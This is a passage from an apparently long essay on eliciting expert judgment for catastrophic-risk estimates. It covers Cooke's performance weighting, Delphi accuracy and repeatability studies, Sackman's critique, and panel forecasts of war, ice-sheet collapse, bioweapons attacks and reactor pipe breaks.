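Here pᵢ is the expected share for interval i, sᵢ is the actual share, and q is the number of seed questions. An interval with no answers adds nothing to D. The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by bad luck. If the answers to ten seed questions fall 1, 4, 5 and 0 in the four intervals, the score is 0.68. If they fall 3, 2, 2 and 3, so that six of the ten lie outside the expert's 90 per cent ranges, the score is 0.0018.

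An expert could get a good calibration score by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the information score rewards narrow ones. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores. Calibration has far more influence, because calibration scores can vary by several orders of magnitude within a panel. If the overconfident expert above has twice the information score of the other, she still gets only half a per cent of their combined weight. Experts with calibration scores below a cutoff get no weight, and the analyst sets the cutoff where the combined estimate scores best on the seed questions. The final estimate is a weighted average of the experts' distributions.

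The weights could greatly change the five experts' mean. If only the expert who said 10 per cent falls below the cutoff and the other four have equal weights, the mean drops from 2.2 to 0.28 per cent. If only the two lowest fall below it and the other three have equal weights, the mean rises to 3.7 per cent. The method can also give all the weight to one expert. In 12 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke (2017) examined in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, the most common version of the weighting gave the same result as the single best expert.

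There is a strong reason to select among experts: fewer than a third of those in the same set of studies were statistically accurate individually, as Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation*. It is harder to show that the weights improve new estimates. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of an earlier set of 45 studies, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the analysts had judged the weights using the same formula and seed questions that set them.

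Cross-validation deals with the second problem. Colson and Cooke repeatedly set the weights on 80 per cent of a study's seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand if the two were equally good. Their advantage came from giving narrower ranges. Their information score was about double that of equal weights, but their calibration score was only about three-quarters as high. This may make them a poor choice for estimating catastrophic risk, since a range that is too narrow can leave out the possibility the panel was supposed to assess.

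Some earlier tests had removed one seed question at a time and found a smaller advantage or none. Cooke thinks this design is biased. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80 per cent chance of heads, another gives it 20 per cent, and it lands heads and tails equally often. The experts deserve equal weights, which produce a forecast of 50 per cent. If the tester removes one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert four to one, and the combined chance of tails falls to 32 per cent. The tester then scores that forecast on the removed tail.

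*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's warning that weights are themselves uncertain, a problem that equal weighting avoids. Ten seed questions give little evidence of an expert's accuracy, and they give even less if the answers depend on each other, as they would for five questions about the same wet winter. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this dependence. The weights seem most useful when a panel contains some very poor judges. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026), which applies them to panels of language models, equal averaging was competitive when all the models were strong but became fragile once unreliable ones were added.

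An expert may be good at estimating last year's river levels and bad at judging a flood unlike any on record. Cooke's main safeguard is to take the seed questions "from the experts' field", and he has some evidence that the scores reflect relevant knowledge. When he and Louis Goossens tested teachers and students at a technical training institution, the teachers scored significantly better on technical questions. Colson and Cooke accept that a true test would require observing the quantities of interest, and reply that people consult experts because such observations are rarely available. That justifies cross-validation as a substitute, but cross-validation only tests whether scores on some answerable questions predict performance on others. An expert can also place her 95th percentile perfectly and still be wildly wrong about the worst 1 in 10,000 cases.

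### Whole distributions and individual answers

Experts who estimate a quantity, such as the number of deaths in an epidemic, often give a full probability distribution. Two simple ways of averaging these distributions can produce opposite conclusions. Suppose one expert's 90 per cent range is 1 to 2 million deaths and another's is 8 to 10 million. Averaging the percentiles gives a range of 4.5 to 6 million, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the probabilities keeps both ranges plausible and gives about a 48 per cent chance of more than 8 million deaths, whereas averaging the percentiles makes that chance negligible.

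Averaging percentiles tends to make a panel overconfident. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke tried it on the same 33 studies in a 2016 analysis cited by Colson and Cooke. In 18 of them, the results were inaccurate enough to fail a standard statistical test at the 5 per cent level. For a yes-or-no event, averaging the experts' probability distributions means taking the arithmetic mean of their probabilities.

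Any of these pooled figures should be shown with the individual answers. Five experts who all say 2.2 per cent have the same mean as the five in the example, but a government might act on the unanimous panel's answer and commission more research after the divided panel's. The 2025 study of 272 experts uses panel means, which a few high estimates can dominate. Even hundreds of answers fit on one chart with a logarithmic scale.

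Without the individual answers, a reader also can't tell how far wrong a pooled yearly probability will be when converted to a longer period. Suppose the five estimates were yearly probabilities. Their mean of 2.2 per cent a year comes to 89 per cent over a century. But converting each estimate first gives 0.1, 1, 9.5, 63 and almost 100 per cent, with a mean of only 35 per cent, which is the correct figure if one expert is right and nobody knows which. With the geometric mean of odds, pooling first gives the lower figure, 10 per cent compared with 37 per cent for converting first. Only the median is the same both ways, at 9.5 per cent.

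## Accuracy and repeatability on questions with known answers

Researchers can measure a panel's accuracy by asking it questions whose answers are already known or soon will be. Most of these tests have used almanac facts or short-term forecasts, and most of the panellists have been students. On such questions Delphi is usually more accurate than an ordinary meeting or a simple average of separate estimates, but often only slightly. Fewer researchers have checked whether a second panel would give the same answer.

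### Averages and meetings as rivals

Dalkey's 1968 RAND experiments were an early large-scale test. Fourteen groups of 11 to 30 students gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 almanac questions. Dalkey found that, more often than not, face-to-face discussion made a group's estimate less accurate and anonymous feedback made it more accurate.

Rowe and Wright reviewed this and later experiments in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). Delphi did better than the average of separate estimates in 12 studies, worse in two, and equally well in two. It did better than ordinary meetings in five studies, worse in one, and equally well in two.

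If Delphi and averaging were equally good, a score at least as favourable to Delphi as 12 to two would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. But this count includes slight or partial advantages as full wins. Of the twelve favourable studies listed in Rowe and Wright's later chapter, only five reported a statistically significant rise in accuracy between rounds. Two of those five, both by Robert Erffmeyer and colleagues, may analyse the same data. In another five, Delphi was better more often than not, or its advantage was not statistically significant. In the last two, it helped only under certain conditions.

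Many of the studies also compared Delphi with the panel's own first-round average. This keeps the people the same, but it counts any improvement from rethinking as an effect of Delphi. Researchers who added a control group without feedback generally found that feedback added nothing or even did harm. Rowe and Wright attribute this to the fact that most experimenters sent back only averages, without reasons. That is plausible, and their own experiment with rationales supports it, but it means that the 12-to-two result is mostly evidence about a simplified form of Delphi.

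The evidence against meetings is weaker. A score of at least five studies to one against them would occur by chance about 11 per cent of the time. Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, removed two studies that did not measure the accuracy of numerical estimates, which left three studies against meetings, one in favour and two ties.

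One of the five wins came from an exercise in which groups decided what equipment the crew of a spaceship stranded on the moon would need. The Delphi groups came closest to the answer from NASA's experts, which counted as correct, but the Dutch researcher Fred Woudenberg doubted that it was. If he was right, the exercise measured agreement with another group of experts rather than accuracy.

Delphi has not clearly outperformed the nominal group technique, which adds open discussion. Nominal groups did better in two of the studies that Rowe and Wright cite, Delphi did better in one, and three found no notable difference. Delphi's main advantages over that method are that it is cheap and requires no travel.

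Woudenberg's own review (1991) was more sceptical. Häder (1996), in *Zur Evaluation der Delphi-Technik*, reports that Woudenberg compared methods across 14 studies and concluded that accuracy depends largely on factors other than the method, such as the group leader's ability, the participants' motivation and the quality of the instructions. According to Graefe and Armstrong, he found Delphi slightly better than unstructured discussion. The two reviews agree on the direction of the effect but not on how much it matters. If Woudenberg is right, Delphi's average record is a poor predictor of any particular panel's accuracy, because a careless facilitator can reduce accuracy by more than the method improves it.

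### One experiment with four methods

Graefe and Armstrong's own experiment gives a better idea of the size of the gains. They randomly assigned 227 University of Pennsylvania students to 44 groups, most with four to six members. Eleven groups used each of four methods: an ordinary meeting, a nominal group, a two-round Delphi with comments, and a prediction market, in which people trade contracts whose final value depends on the correct answer.

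All the groups answered the same ten questions. For one question, they estimated the percentage of Americans who were 65 or older in 2000, given that the figure was 4.1 per cent in 1900. The researchers measured each error in percentage points.

| Method | Average error | Questions on which it beat meetings | Questions on which it did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 | 2 | 0 |
| Nominal groups | 5.92 | 1 | 1 |
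| Prediction markets | 7.07 | 0 | 3 |
| Meetings | 7.21 | – | – |

The last two columns count only statistically significant differences. Delphi's average error was 22 per cent smaller than the meetings', but the differences between the four methods were not significant across all ten questions combined. With 11 groups per method, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate advantage.

Delphi was the only method that significantly improved on a simple average of its members' first estimates, and Graefe and Armstrong call the gain modest. They had chosen questions on which nobody was likely to have special knowledge, so the students had little to teach each other. The students in the meetings also had no boss among them. The researchers expected meetings to do worse in a company or ministry, where junior people hesitate to contradict senior ones, and Delphi to do better when each panellist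 knows something the others don't. Both expectations are reasonable, but the experiment did not test them.

The Delphi groups were the most confident in their results, although they also reported the most disagreement. The groups that held meetings were the least confident. A panel can evidently be much more confident in its procedure than the procedure's measured advantage justifies.

Graefe also compared Delphi with prediction markets in a field experiment in his thesis, *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods*. The markets did as well as Delphi on long-term forecasting problems.

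### Less success with probabilities

Catastrophic risk panels estimate the probability of events, and the experiments closest to that task are among the least favourable to Delphi. David Gustafson and colleagues (1973) asked groups for subjective likelihoods. Delphi was less accurate than the average of its own first-round answers on seven of eight items, and less accurate than a separate set of averaged estimates on six. Ordinary meetings did slightly better than Delphi. Gregory Fischer (1981) compared four ways of combining probability forecasts and found no substantial difference between them.

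Frederick Parenté and colleagues (1984) asked panels whether and when events would happen. Accuracy improved between rounds only on the question of when. Klaus Brockhoff (1975) found that Delphi groups were more accurate than face-to-face groups on almanac questions but less accurate on forecasts, though the forecasts may simply have been harder.

These studies are few and small, and better feedback might have changed their results. But they make it unsafe to assume that any advantage Delphi has in estimating populations or dates extends to estimating probabilities.

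Häder tested Delphi in 1994 and 1995 by asking two panels, of 20 and 32 people, to estimate how the German public had answered survey questions. This task lies between answering factual questions and forecasting. Each panel went through three rounds and saw averages and measures of spread between rounds. The error shrank in 37 of 58 tasks and grew in the other 21. How often it shrank varied widely with the form of the question. It shrank on nine of ten tasks with four answer options, but on only three of eight with two options.

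He also checked whether the true value lay within the range of the panel's final answers. In 12 of the 58 tasks it was below the lowest answer or above the highest. In 22 it fell outside the middle 80 per cent of answers. A reader who treated that middle 80 per cent as the range of reasonable possibilities would have been wrong more than a third of the time, even though the panellists had plenty of relevant experience.

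### Would a second panel agree?

Dalkey compared repeatability to reproducing an experiment, in that another analyst using the same approach with different experts should get a similar answer. In his tests, he drew both groups in each pair at random from the same students, who had all answered under the same conditions. But a real second panel would have different members, and often a different facilitator who would summarize their reasons differently.

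Duffield's *The Delphi Technique* (1993) comes closer to that situation. She asked two panels of registered nurses in New South Wales, all managers or involved in management education, to identify the competencies that nurse managers need. The two panels largely agreed. This is encouraging evidence of what the nursing profession thinks, but it doesn't show that nurses with those competencies manage wards better. Both panels came from one profession and had probably absorbed the same ideas about management, so they would also have agreed if those ideas were mistaken.

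The comparisons of experts with lay people described earlier are also rough tests of repeatability. Bell Canada's experts and housewives gave similar forecasts despite their very different backgrounds, which makes shared training a less likely explanation for the agreement. However, they may have read the same newspapers, and they answered the same questionnaire. If a question contains an anchor, two panels can agree because both followed it. A facilitator who suspects this can reword the question for the second panel, but a difference between the panels could then come from the wording or the people.

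Individuals are fairly consistent when they estimate the same probability twice. Rowe and Wright cite a 1967 evaluation of several studies of this by Lee Roy Beach and Lawrence Phillips. The correlations between the first and second estimates were all above 0.88, except in one study where students gave odds and the correlation was 0.66.

Two panels can disagree widely even when their estimates are highly correlated. Suppose one panel gives three disasters probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 per cent, and a second gives them 1, 2 and 4 per cent. The correlation is perfect because both sets of estimates rise in the same proportions, but the second panel thinks each disaster is ten times as likely. For a government deciding how much to spend on prevention, the ratio between the panels' estimates is more informative than the correlation.

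Woudenberg postponed a definite conclusion, but thought the evidence suggested that a general level of repeatability for Delphi "can hardly be expected to exist". Häder connects this with the great variety of procedures called Delphi. The repeatability found with one pair of nursing panels is little help in predicting the repeatability for two panels of engineers who see different feedback and answer different questions.

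When nobody can check an estimate of catastrophic risk directly, disagreement between panels is more informative than agreement. If one panel puts the yearly risk of an accident at 0.1 per cent and another at 10 per cent, at least one of them must be wrong by a factor of ten or more, whatever the true risk is. If both say 0.1 per cent, they may both be right or both be wrong by the same amount, so their agreement doesn't confirm the estimate.

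### Sackman's attack and the replies

By the early 1970s, companies and governments had commissioned hundreds of Delphi studies, but few people had tested the method. Sackman (1974) examined about 150 of these studies in *Delphi Assessment*, a RAND report for the Air Force. He recommended that institutions, companies and governments stop using conventional Delphi until someone had established its scientific basis. The book version, *Delphi Critique*, followed a year later.

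Helmer, one of Delphi's inventors, called Sackman's report a "singularly vituperative attack" that rested almost entirely on misconceptions. Much of a 1975 issue of *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* consisted of responses to the report. Joseph Coates, a technology-assessment specialist, argued that people use Delphi to reach considered judgements on problems too complex to model, so Sackman was wrong to judge it as a way of producing scientific knowledge. Peter Goldschmidt conceded that many Delphi studies were poor, but objected that Sackman had blamed the method for its users' failings.

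Sackman complained that Delphi organisers wrote their questionnaires informally and seldom tried them out. He judged their practice by the American Psychological Association's standards for psychological tests, which require evidence that a test gives consistent results and measures what it is supposed to. He expected the objection that a Delphi is not a psychological test, and answered that it is nearly always a questionnaire and so has a questionnaire's weaknesses.

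The reply is partly convincing. A test measures the person who takes it, but a Delphi uses people to measure something else, so it can fail some of those standards and still give a good estimate. But later research has supported his concern about wording. AI Impacts, for example, got a median twice as high from one wording of its extinction question as from another. Pilot tests might have revealed the problem before anyone reported a figure.

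He also objected that organisers chose "experts" without a fixed rule that other researchers could repeat, then relied on the word to give their results authority. Later evidence supports his call for a clear definition. Jean-Claude Larréché and Reza Moinpour (1983) improved a group's estimates by keeping only the members who did best on an external measure of expertise, but selecting the most confident members did not help.

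The same line of research weakens Sackman's stronger claim, that experts and laymen often give indistinguishable results. Marvin Jolson and Gerald Rossow (1971) ran separate panels of computing-company staff and naval personnel on almanac questions. Accuracy rose between rounds when the questions were in a panel's own field and fell when they were not. The choice of experts can therefore matter a great deal, which is a good reason to define who counts as an expert, but not to use laymen instead.

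Sackman accused Delphi organisers of producing "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". He compared the process to the autokinetic effect, an illusion in which a fixed point of light in a dark room seems to move. When people estimate the movement together, their estimates converge. The later false-feedback experiment and Dalkey's finding that panels converge too much both support him. But his criticism applies best to a Delphi that gives panellists only numbers as feedback, since seeing reasons tends to move them in the right direction.

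His most serious charge was that nobody had shown Delphi forecasts to be accurate by comparing them with events. Coates's reply avoids this charge but makes the estimates much less useful. If Delphi provides wisdom and not knowledge, a government can read a panel's arguments but has no particular reason to put its "2 per cent" into a calculation of expected losses. Harold Linstone and Murray Turoff took a similar position in their collection *The Delphi Method* (1975), where they defined Delphi as a way of structuring group communication and called it more of an art than a science.

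Woudenberg's conclusion that leadership and instructions affect accuracy more than the choice of method gives Goldschmidt's reply some support. But if defenders blame every bad result on bad practice, no result could count against Delphi. To avoid this, they would have to define good practice in advance and then test it.

Rowe and Wright (1996), in *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting*, still found shortcomings in research on the validity of structured group techniques. They urged researchers to study the processes that make estimates better or worse instead of ranking whole methods. Three years later, J. Scott Armstrong observed in *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* that there were few validation studies and that these often left out the relevant conditions.

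Sackman's recommendation to abandon Delphi went further than his evidence. He admitted that he had "suggested, but not proven" that most Delphi results were unreliable and invalid. He wanted organisations to switch to "demonstrably superior" questionnaire techniques, but he compared Delphi with the professional standards for such techniques and did not test whether a questionnaire that met them would forecast better. Later experiments found Delphi somewhat more accurate than the usual alternatives, so his recommendation looks too strong. Almost none of those experiments lasted long enough to address his doubts about long-range forecasts.

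### Japan's forecasts, twenty years later

Japan has the longest series of Delphi forecasts that can be compared with events. The first national survey took place in 1971 and the ninth in 2009, according to Dayé. Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy, which runs the surveys, asks experts when specific innovations will be made, when Japanese society will adopt them, how important each will be, and which sectors will drive it. It sends the same questionnaire to the same people at least twice.

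Twenty years after the first survey, assessors could compare 530 of its questions with what had happened. Häder says the results were considered positive overall, and cites a 1993 report from the German research ministry. Most of the forecasts had come true at least in part, but far fewer had come true in full.

A panel's success rate depends heavily on how assessors define success. Suppose that of a panel's 100 forecasts, 20 come true in full by the date the panel gave, 25 come true in full but later, 30 come true in part, and 25 do not come true. The success rate is 20 per cent if assessors require the right date, 45 per cent if they ignore dates, and 75 per cent if they also accept partial success. Partial success can be hard to judge. If a panel forecast a cure for cancer and doctors can now cure some cancers, one assessor may accept the forecast and another may reject it.

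Even a clear success rate has to be compared with a baseline. The organisers of a technology survey choose developments that already look promising, so many would come true whatever the panel said. To measure the panel's contribution, an assessor would have to compare its final dates with those from a simple rule, such as extending past trends, or with the panel's own first-round answers. A forecast can also help cause what it predicts. If a ministry reads that experts expect a new material within ten years and funds research on it, the material may arrive on time because of the forecast.

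The surveys show that panels can make useful forecasts about technology decades ahead, which experiments with students guessing at almanac facts could not show. But the panellists were extrapolating from research programmes they knew, and the surveys mostly tested whether an expected development arrived. By contrast, nearly all the disasters on a catastrophe panel's list will probably not happen in any twenty-year period, so a panel that called every one of them impossible would have an excellent success rate until one of them happened.

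### From almanac facts to unprecedented events

Dalkey divided the information behind decisions into three kinds: knowledge, which has strong evidence behind it; speculation, which has little or none; and opinion, which falls in between. His experiments were about opinion, since the students did not know the answers but had some basis for a guess. He thought some of his results might also apply to speculation, but doubted how much "refined speculation" would help a decision-maker. Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2007), in *Methods to Elicit Forecasts from Groups*, likewise recommend Delphi for almost any estimate except where complexity or ignorance rules it out.

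A catastrophe's place on Dalkey's scale depends on what the panellists know. A panel on reactor accidents can use component failure rates and records of near misses. A panel estimating the chance that a technology nobody has built will kill a billion people has much less evidence. The method can improve an estimate only if someone on the panel knows something useful and the others recognise it. Otherwise the panellists just exchange guesses, as Dalkey's students did when they shared their reasons.

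The naval and computing panels are an important precedent because Delphi improved their estimates within their own fields and worsened them outside. A virologist estimating how fast a known virus spreads is working within her field, but she is largely outside it if asked whether governments would keep order after half their citizens had died.

The usual measure of error, in percentage points, is also poorly suited to rare events, where the ratio between the estimate and the true value matters more. Graefe and Armstrong's Delphi groups missed by 5.62 percentage points on average. That error is tolerable when estimating the share of elderly people in a population, but it would be much larger than the difference between a 0.1 per cent risk and a 1 per cent risk. Errors may well be smaller in percentage points when the true value is close to zero, but we can't tell from the experiments how large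 they would be as a ratio.

Forecasters can often correct their optimism by looking at similar cases. Rowe and Wright describe a survey in which 80 per cent of entrepreneurs put their chance of success at 70 per cent or more, although only about a third of new businesses survived. Asking them what share of new businesses survive would have made their estimates more accurate. A panel assessing an unprecedented disaster has either no similar cases to consult or several sets of cases that lead to different estimates. For example, it might compare a new technology with earlier technologies, none of which caused extinction, or with the arrival of a more capable species, which often went badly for other species.

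The tendency to move toward the median probably carries over to catastrophic risks better than the gains in accuracy do, because panellists have even less reason to hold their position when nothing in their experience could prove them right. The final spread of estimates is therefore likely to be at least as misleading for a catastrophe as it was in Häder's tests.

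## Delphi estimates of war, ice-sheet collapse, bioweapons and reactor accidents

Expert panels have estimated the risk of a third world war, an ice-sheet collapse, a large attack with biological weapons and a broken pipe in a nuclear reactor. In the years since, the worst has not happened in any of these cases. That outcome fits a forecast of 1 per cent nearly as well as one of 25 per cent, so it does little to show which panels estimated well.

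### A major war within 25 years

The war estimate comes from a RAND exercise that *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes in unusual detail. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Of those 82, 42 were RAND staff or consultants. The other 40 included the writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. There were six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and an average of 14.5 people answered each one.

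The war panel estimated the probability of "another major war" in the first questionnaire, in June 1963, and in the last, in January 1964. The median for the next 10 years was 10 per cent both times. For the next 25 years, the report gives 25 per cent in its summary and 20 per cent in its closing comments. The 25 per cent is probably the June figure and the 20 per cent the January one, because the report says that the estimates fell between the two dates and mentions only the 10-year median as unchanged.

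Another passage fits this reading. It puts the chance of reaching 1984 without a world war at 80 to 85 per cent, or a 15 to 20 per cent chance of war over 20 years. If the risk is the same every year, a 20 per cent chance over 25 years is equal to 16 per cent over 20 years, which is within that range. A 25 per cent chance is equal to almost 21 per cent, which is just above it.

Whether the major war happened depends on how it is defined. In their sketch of the year 1984, Gordon and Helmer write of a "third world war", and none had broken out by 1974 or 1989. If any war that killed more than a million people counted, Vietnam would qualify, and the event the panel gave a 10 per cent probability would have happened.

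The fall in the estimates is hard to interpret because the panel kept changing. Eighteen people answered the first questionnaire and 17 the last, but of the roughly 32 who took part, only six answered all four and 17 answered just one. Gordon and Helmer therefore looked separately at those who had answered both the first and the last, and found that none had raised their 10-year estimate and that the median cut was a fifth. They thought that events had made the panellists more hopeful. In August 1963, for example, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But the panellists had also seen each other's views, and the study can't separate the two influences.

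The panel thought a war would most likely grow out of a political crisis (45 per cent) or a smaller war already under way (37 per cent), rather than start inadvertently (11 per cent) or with a surprise attack (7 per cent). The panellists also proposed 42 ways to make war less likely, then estimated the risk if governments vigorously pursued the measures they favoured. The median estimate of the 10-year risk fell by 75 per cent, but Gordon and Helmer calculated that the median panellist had lowered their own estimate by only 25 per cent.

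Suppose three panellists first put the risk at 2, 10 and 40 per cent, and then at 2, 2.5 and 30 per cent if the measures are taken. The median estimate falls from 10 to 2.5 per cent, a cut of 75 per cent, but the panellists' individual cuts are 0, 75 and 25 per cent, with a median of 25. A government that read only the 75 per cent figure would greatly overestimate most members' faith in the measures.

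Gordon and Helmer called even a 20 per cent chance of war "clearly intolerable" and urged a major effort to prevent one. If governments respond to such a warning, the forecast can help to make itself wrong. One critic thought this made the whole exercise circular, because stating a probability would change it. Gordon and Helmer answered with some algebra. Let f(x) be the probability of war if the panel announces a probability of x. The panel can look for a value that remains correct after it has been announced:

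f(x₀) = x₀

For instance, if the risk would be 24 per cent without an announcement, and each percentage point announced lowers it by 0.2 points, then f(x) = 0.24 − 0.2x and the consistent forecast, where x = f(x), is 20 per cent. The forecast is therefore not circular, but panellists would have to guess how governments will react. Gordon and Helmer admitted that some panellists might also be tempted to give the number they thought would do the most good.

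### Moon bases and clever machines

Other forecasts from the 1964 study are easier to check. Some were good, but many were far too early.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4.3 billion people in 1984 | About 4.8 billion |
| 5.1 billion people in 2000 | About 6.1 billion |
| A global system of communications satellites by 1968 | In place in 1969 |
| A permanent base on the Moon by 1984 | None so far |
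| People fly past Mars and Venus by 1984 | Nobody has |
| Controlled fusion power by 1986 | No power station so far |
| A machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests by 1990 | Not by 1990, or by 2000 |

The population panel's forecasts were well below an extrapolation of past growth, mainly because the panel expected people to accept birth control quickly. World population was growing by about 2 per cent a year in the early 1960s. Applying that rate to the study's starting figure of 3.1 billion gives about 6.4 billion for 2000, which is much closer to the actual population than the panel's forecast of 5.1 billion. Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a short retrospective for RAND, notes that the panel expected 8 billion people by 2100, but the population had already reached 7.8 billion in 2020.

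The space panel agreed closely about the next 15 years, when events mostly depended on official timetables, but budget cuts after the Moon landings invalidated those timetables. Uncertainty was greater for events further in the future. For an event that a panel expected in 36 years, the interquartile range averaged 24 to 60 years ahead, a spread equal to the expected wait.

Convergence made the IQ forecast worse. In the third questionnaire, the automation panel's median was 1995, with an interquartile range of 1985 to 2025. Gordon and Helmer then clarified that the machine only had to answer printed questions, some of them with diagrams. In the final round, the median moved to 1990 and the range narrowed to 1984 to 2000. A machine first met this description well after 2000, though the exact date is debatable. The earlier range included dates that late, but the final one did not.

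Bauman also lists successes, including artificial organs, oral contraceptives and automatic translation, but a list of memorable hits and misses doesn't measure how accurate the panels were overall. The panels gave dates by which they thought each event had an even chance of happening, so a fair test would check whether about half of the events had happened by their dates.

Helmer (1977), in *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, reports a favourable test of a similar kind. A 1970 survey by Robert Ament at the Institute for the Future, an American research group, found that events had happened about as often as earlier Delphi panels predicted. For example, about 60 per cent of the events given a 60 per cent chance of happening by then had happened. But Helmer was defending a method he had helped to invent, and the survey could check only the first few years of the 1964 forecasts, when the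 panels were extrapolating from projects already under way. Good calibration at 60 per cent is also weak evidence that a panel's 1 per cent forecasts are accurate.

### Five per cent for the ice sheet

If the West Antarctic ice sheet collapsed completely, the sea would rise by about 5 metres. Vaughan, in *West Antarctic Ice Sheet collapse*, traces the fear that climate change could cause this to a 1978 paper by John Mercer. Vaughan and Spouge (2002), in *Risk estimation of collapse of the West Antarctic Ice Sheet*, asked an interdisciplinary panel of experts how likely a collapse was. Overall, the panel thought the ice sheet would most likely not collapse in the next few centuries, but it gave a 5 per cent probability that within 200 years the ice sheet would be raising sea level by at least 10 millimetres a year.

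The news site SpaceNews reported this as a 5 per cent chance that the ice sheet will collapse within 200 years, which is a different and much worse event. At 10 millimetres a year, the sea would rise by a metre in a century, which would be ruinous for many coastal cities, but a rise of 5 metres would take 500 years.

Spouge told reporters that he and his colleagues normally base risk assessments on past accidents. That was impossible here, he said, so they had tried to describe the diversity of scientific opinion. But readers can't see that diversity from the single figure of 5 per cent without the individual answers.

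The period runs until about 2200, so nobody can score the estimate yet. Sea level is now rising by roughly 4 millimetres a year from all causes, so the ice sheet's share is far below the threshold. Scientific opinion has already changed, however. Vaughan subtitled his later paper "the fall and rise of a paradigm", and in 2014 glaciologists reported that part of the ice sheet may already have begun an unstoppable retreat.

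Vaughan and Spouge wrote that the 5 per cent estimate reflected scientific ignorance as well as the unpredictability of the ice, and would change as understanding improved. Such an estimate can be out of date more than a century before the period it covers ends. Asking a new panel the same question every few years would show how much expert opinion had changed.

### A bioweapons attack by 2025

In a Delphi survey published in *Science* in 2015 as *Assessing the bioweapons threat*, Crystal Boddie and colleagues asked experts how likely a large-scale attack with biological weapons was within ten years. The experts disagreed widely. The ten years ended in 2025 without any publicly confirmed attack of that kind.

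The qualification "publicly confirmed" matters because a biological attack can look like a natural outbreak. When Covid-19 appeared, some people suspected a weapon. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2021 that nobody had developed the virus as one, but they remained divided over whether it had escaped from a laboratory. If the evidence had been slightly less clear, experts who disagreed about the forecast in 2015 could also have disagreed about whether it had come true. A facilitator can reduce this problem by naming the judges in advance, as with the AI question earlier, but the judges also need access to evidence that governments may keep secret.

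When assessors score a forecast, they count an attack as "no attack" if police stop it or it fails because the germs die in storage, even though it is evidence that someone was trying. Forecasters who expected an attack may have judged the attackers' intentions correctly but overestimated their competence.

### Broken pipes in reactors

A reactor panel has far more evidence to work with. If a pipe that carries cooling water to the core breaks and the emergency pumps fail to replace the water, the fuel can melt. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, wanted to know how often to expect breaks of different sizes. Small leaks have been common enough to count, but none of the largest coolant pipes in a commercial water-cooled reactor has ever broken completely, so the Commission asked a panel of specialists for estimates. It published them in 2008 in the report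 NUREG-1829.

The procedure was a structured expert elicitation that differed from classical Delphi. The panellists met to discuss the technical issues, so they knew who held which view. Each then gave estimates in an individual interview with the facilitators instead of filling in successive anonymous questionnaires. Afterwards they met again, saw the results and could revise their answers. As in the IDEA protocol, open discussion left panellists less protected from the influence of dominant colleagues, but the interviews let the facilitators ask what each panellist had assumed about details such as the age of a weld.

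The panel also had calculations to start from. Some members used records of past leaks and models of how cracks grow in steel to work out how likely a few reference breaks were, and the others could then estimate how much more or less likely other breaks were. Panellists therefore didn't have to guess a tiny probability from nothing, but they all had the same anchor. If the reference figure is ten times too low, the whole panel's estimates may be ten times too low as well.

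For its main results, the report combined the estimates with a geometric mean instead of an arithmetic one. That choice matters most for the largest pipes, where the experts had the least evidence and so could disagree most.

Operating experience can test the panel's estimates for small pipe breaks but not for the largest ones. If small breaks happen once in 500 reactor-years, a fleet that has run for a combined 5,000 years should have had about ten, and a panel that had predicted one or a hundred would clearly be wrong. If the largest pipes break once in a million reactor-years, the same fleet has a 99.5 per cent chance of having had no such break, and it would still have a 95 per cent chance if the true rate were ten times higher. Accuracy on small breaks is some reason to trust the panel on large ones, but less if large pipes fail for different reasons, such as an earthquake rather than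 slow corrosion.

### How much a quiet period proves

The war panel's outcome shows the general problem. Compare a forecaster who gave a major war a 1 per cent chance within 25 years with another who gave it 25 per cent. The first thought there was a 99 per cent chance of peace, and the second a 75 per cent chance. When the 25 years pass without a war, the evidence favours the first by the ratio of these numbers:

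0.99 / 0.75 = 1.32

A reader who trusted the two equally beforehand should now give the first a 57 per cent chance of being the better judge. On a single forecast of an event that doesn't happen, whoever gave the lower probability always gets the better Brier score, so the gap between their scores, 0.0001 and 0.0625, is weaker evidence than it looks.

It would take 11 independent periods like this, or 275 years, to favour the first forecaster by 20 to 1. A single war would favour the second by 25 to 1, which would outweigh the 11 quiet periods. One war can therefore undo a good record that low forecasts have built up over centuries.

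Another way to test a forecaster is to ask how many events she could forecast, with none of them happening, before her forecasts looked too high. If each event has a 1 per cent chance, as she forecasts, and the events are independent, the chance that none of n events happens is 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5 per cent, a common threshold for a surprising result, only when n reaches about 300.

| Probability stated each time | Forecasts needed before zero events is a 5 per cent surprise |
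|---|---|
| 25% | 11 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

As a rule of thumb, the number of reactor-years without a break needed to cast doubt on an estimate is three divided by the estimated probability per reactor-year. For an estimate of one large pipe break in a million reactor-years, 400 reactors would have to run for 7,500 years without a break to cast doubt on it by this test alone. The test could show only that the estimate was too high.

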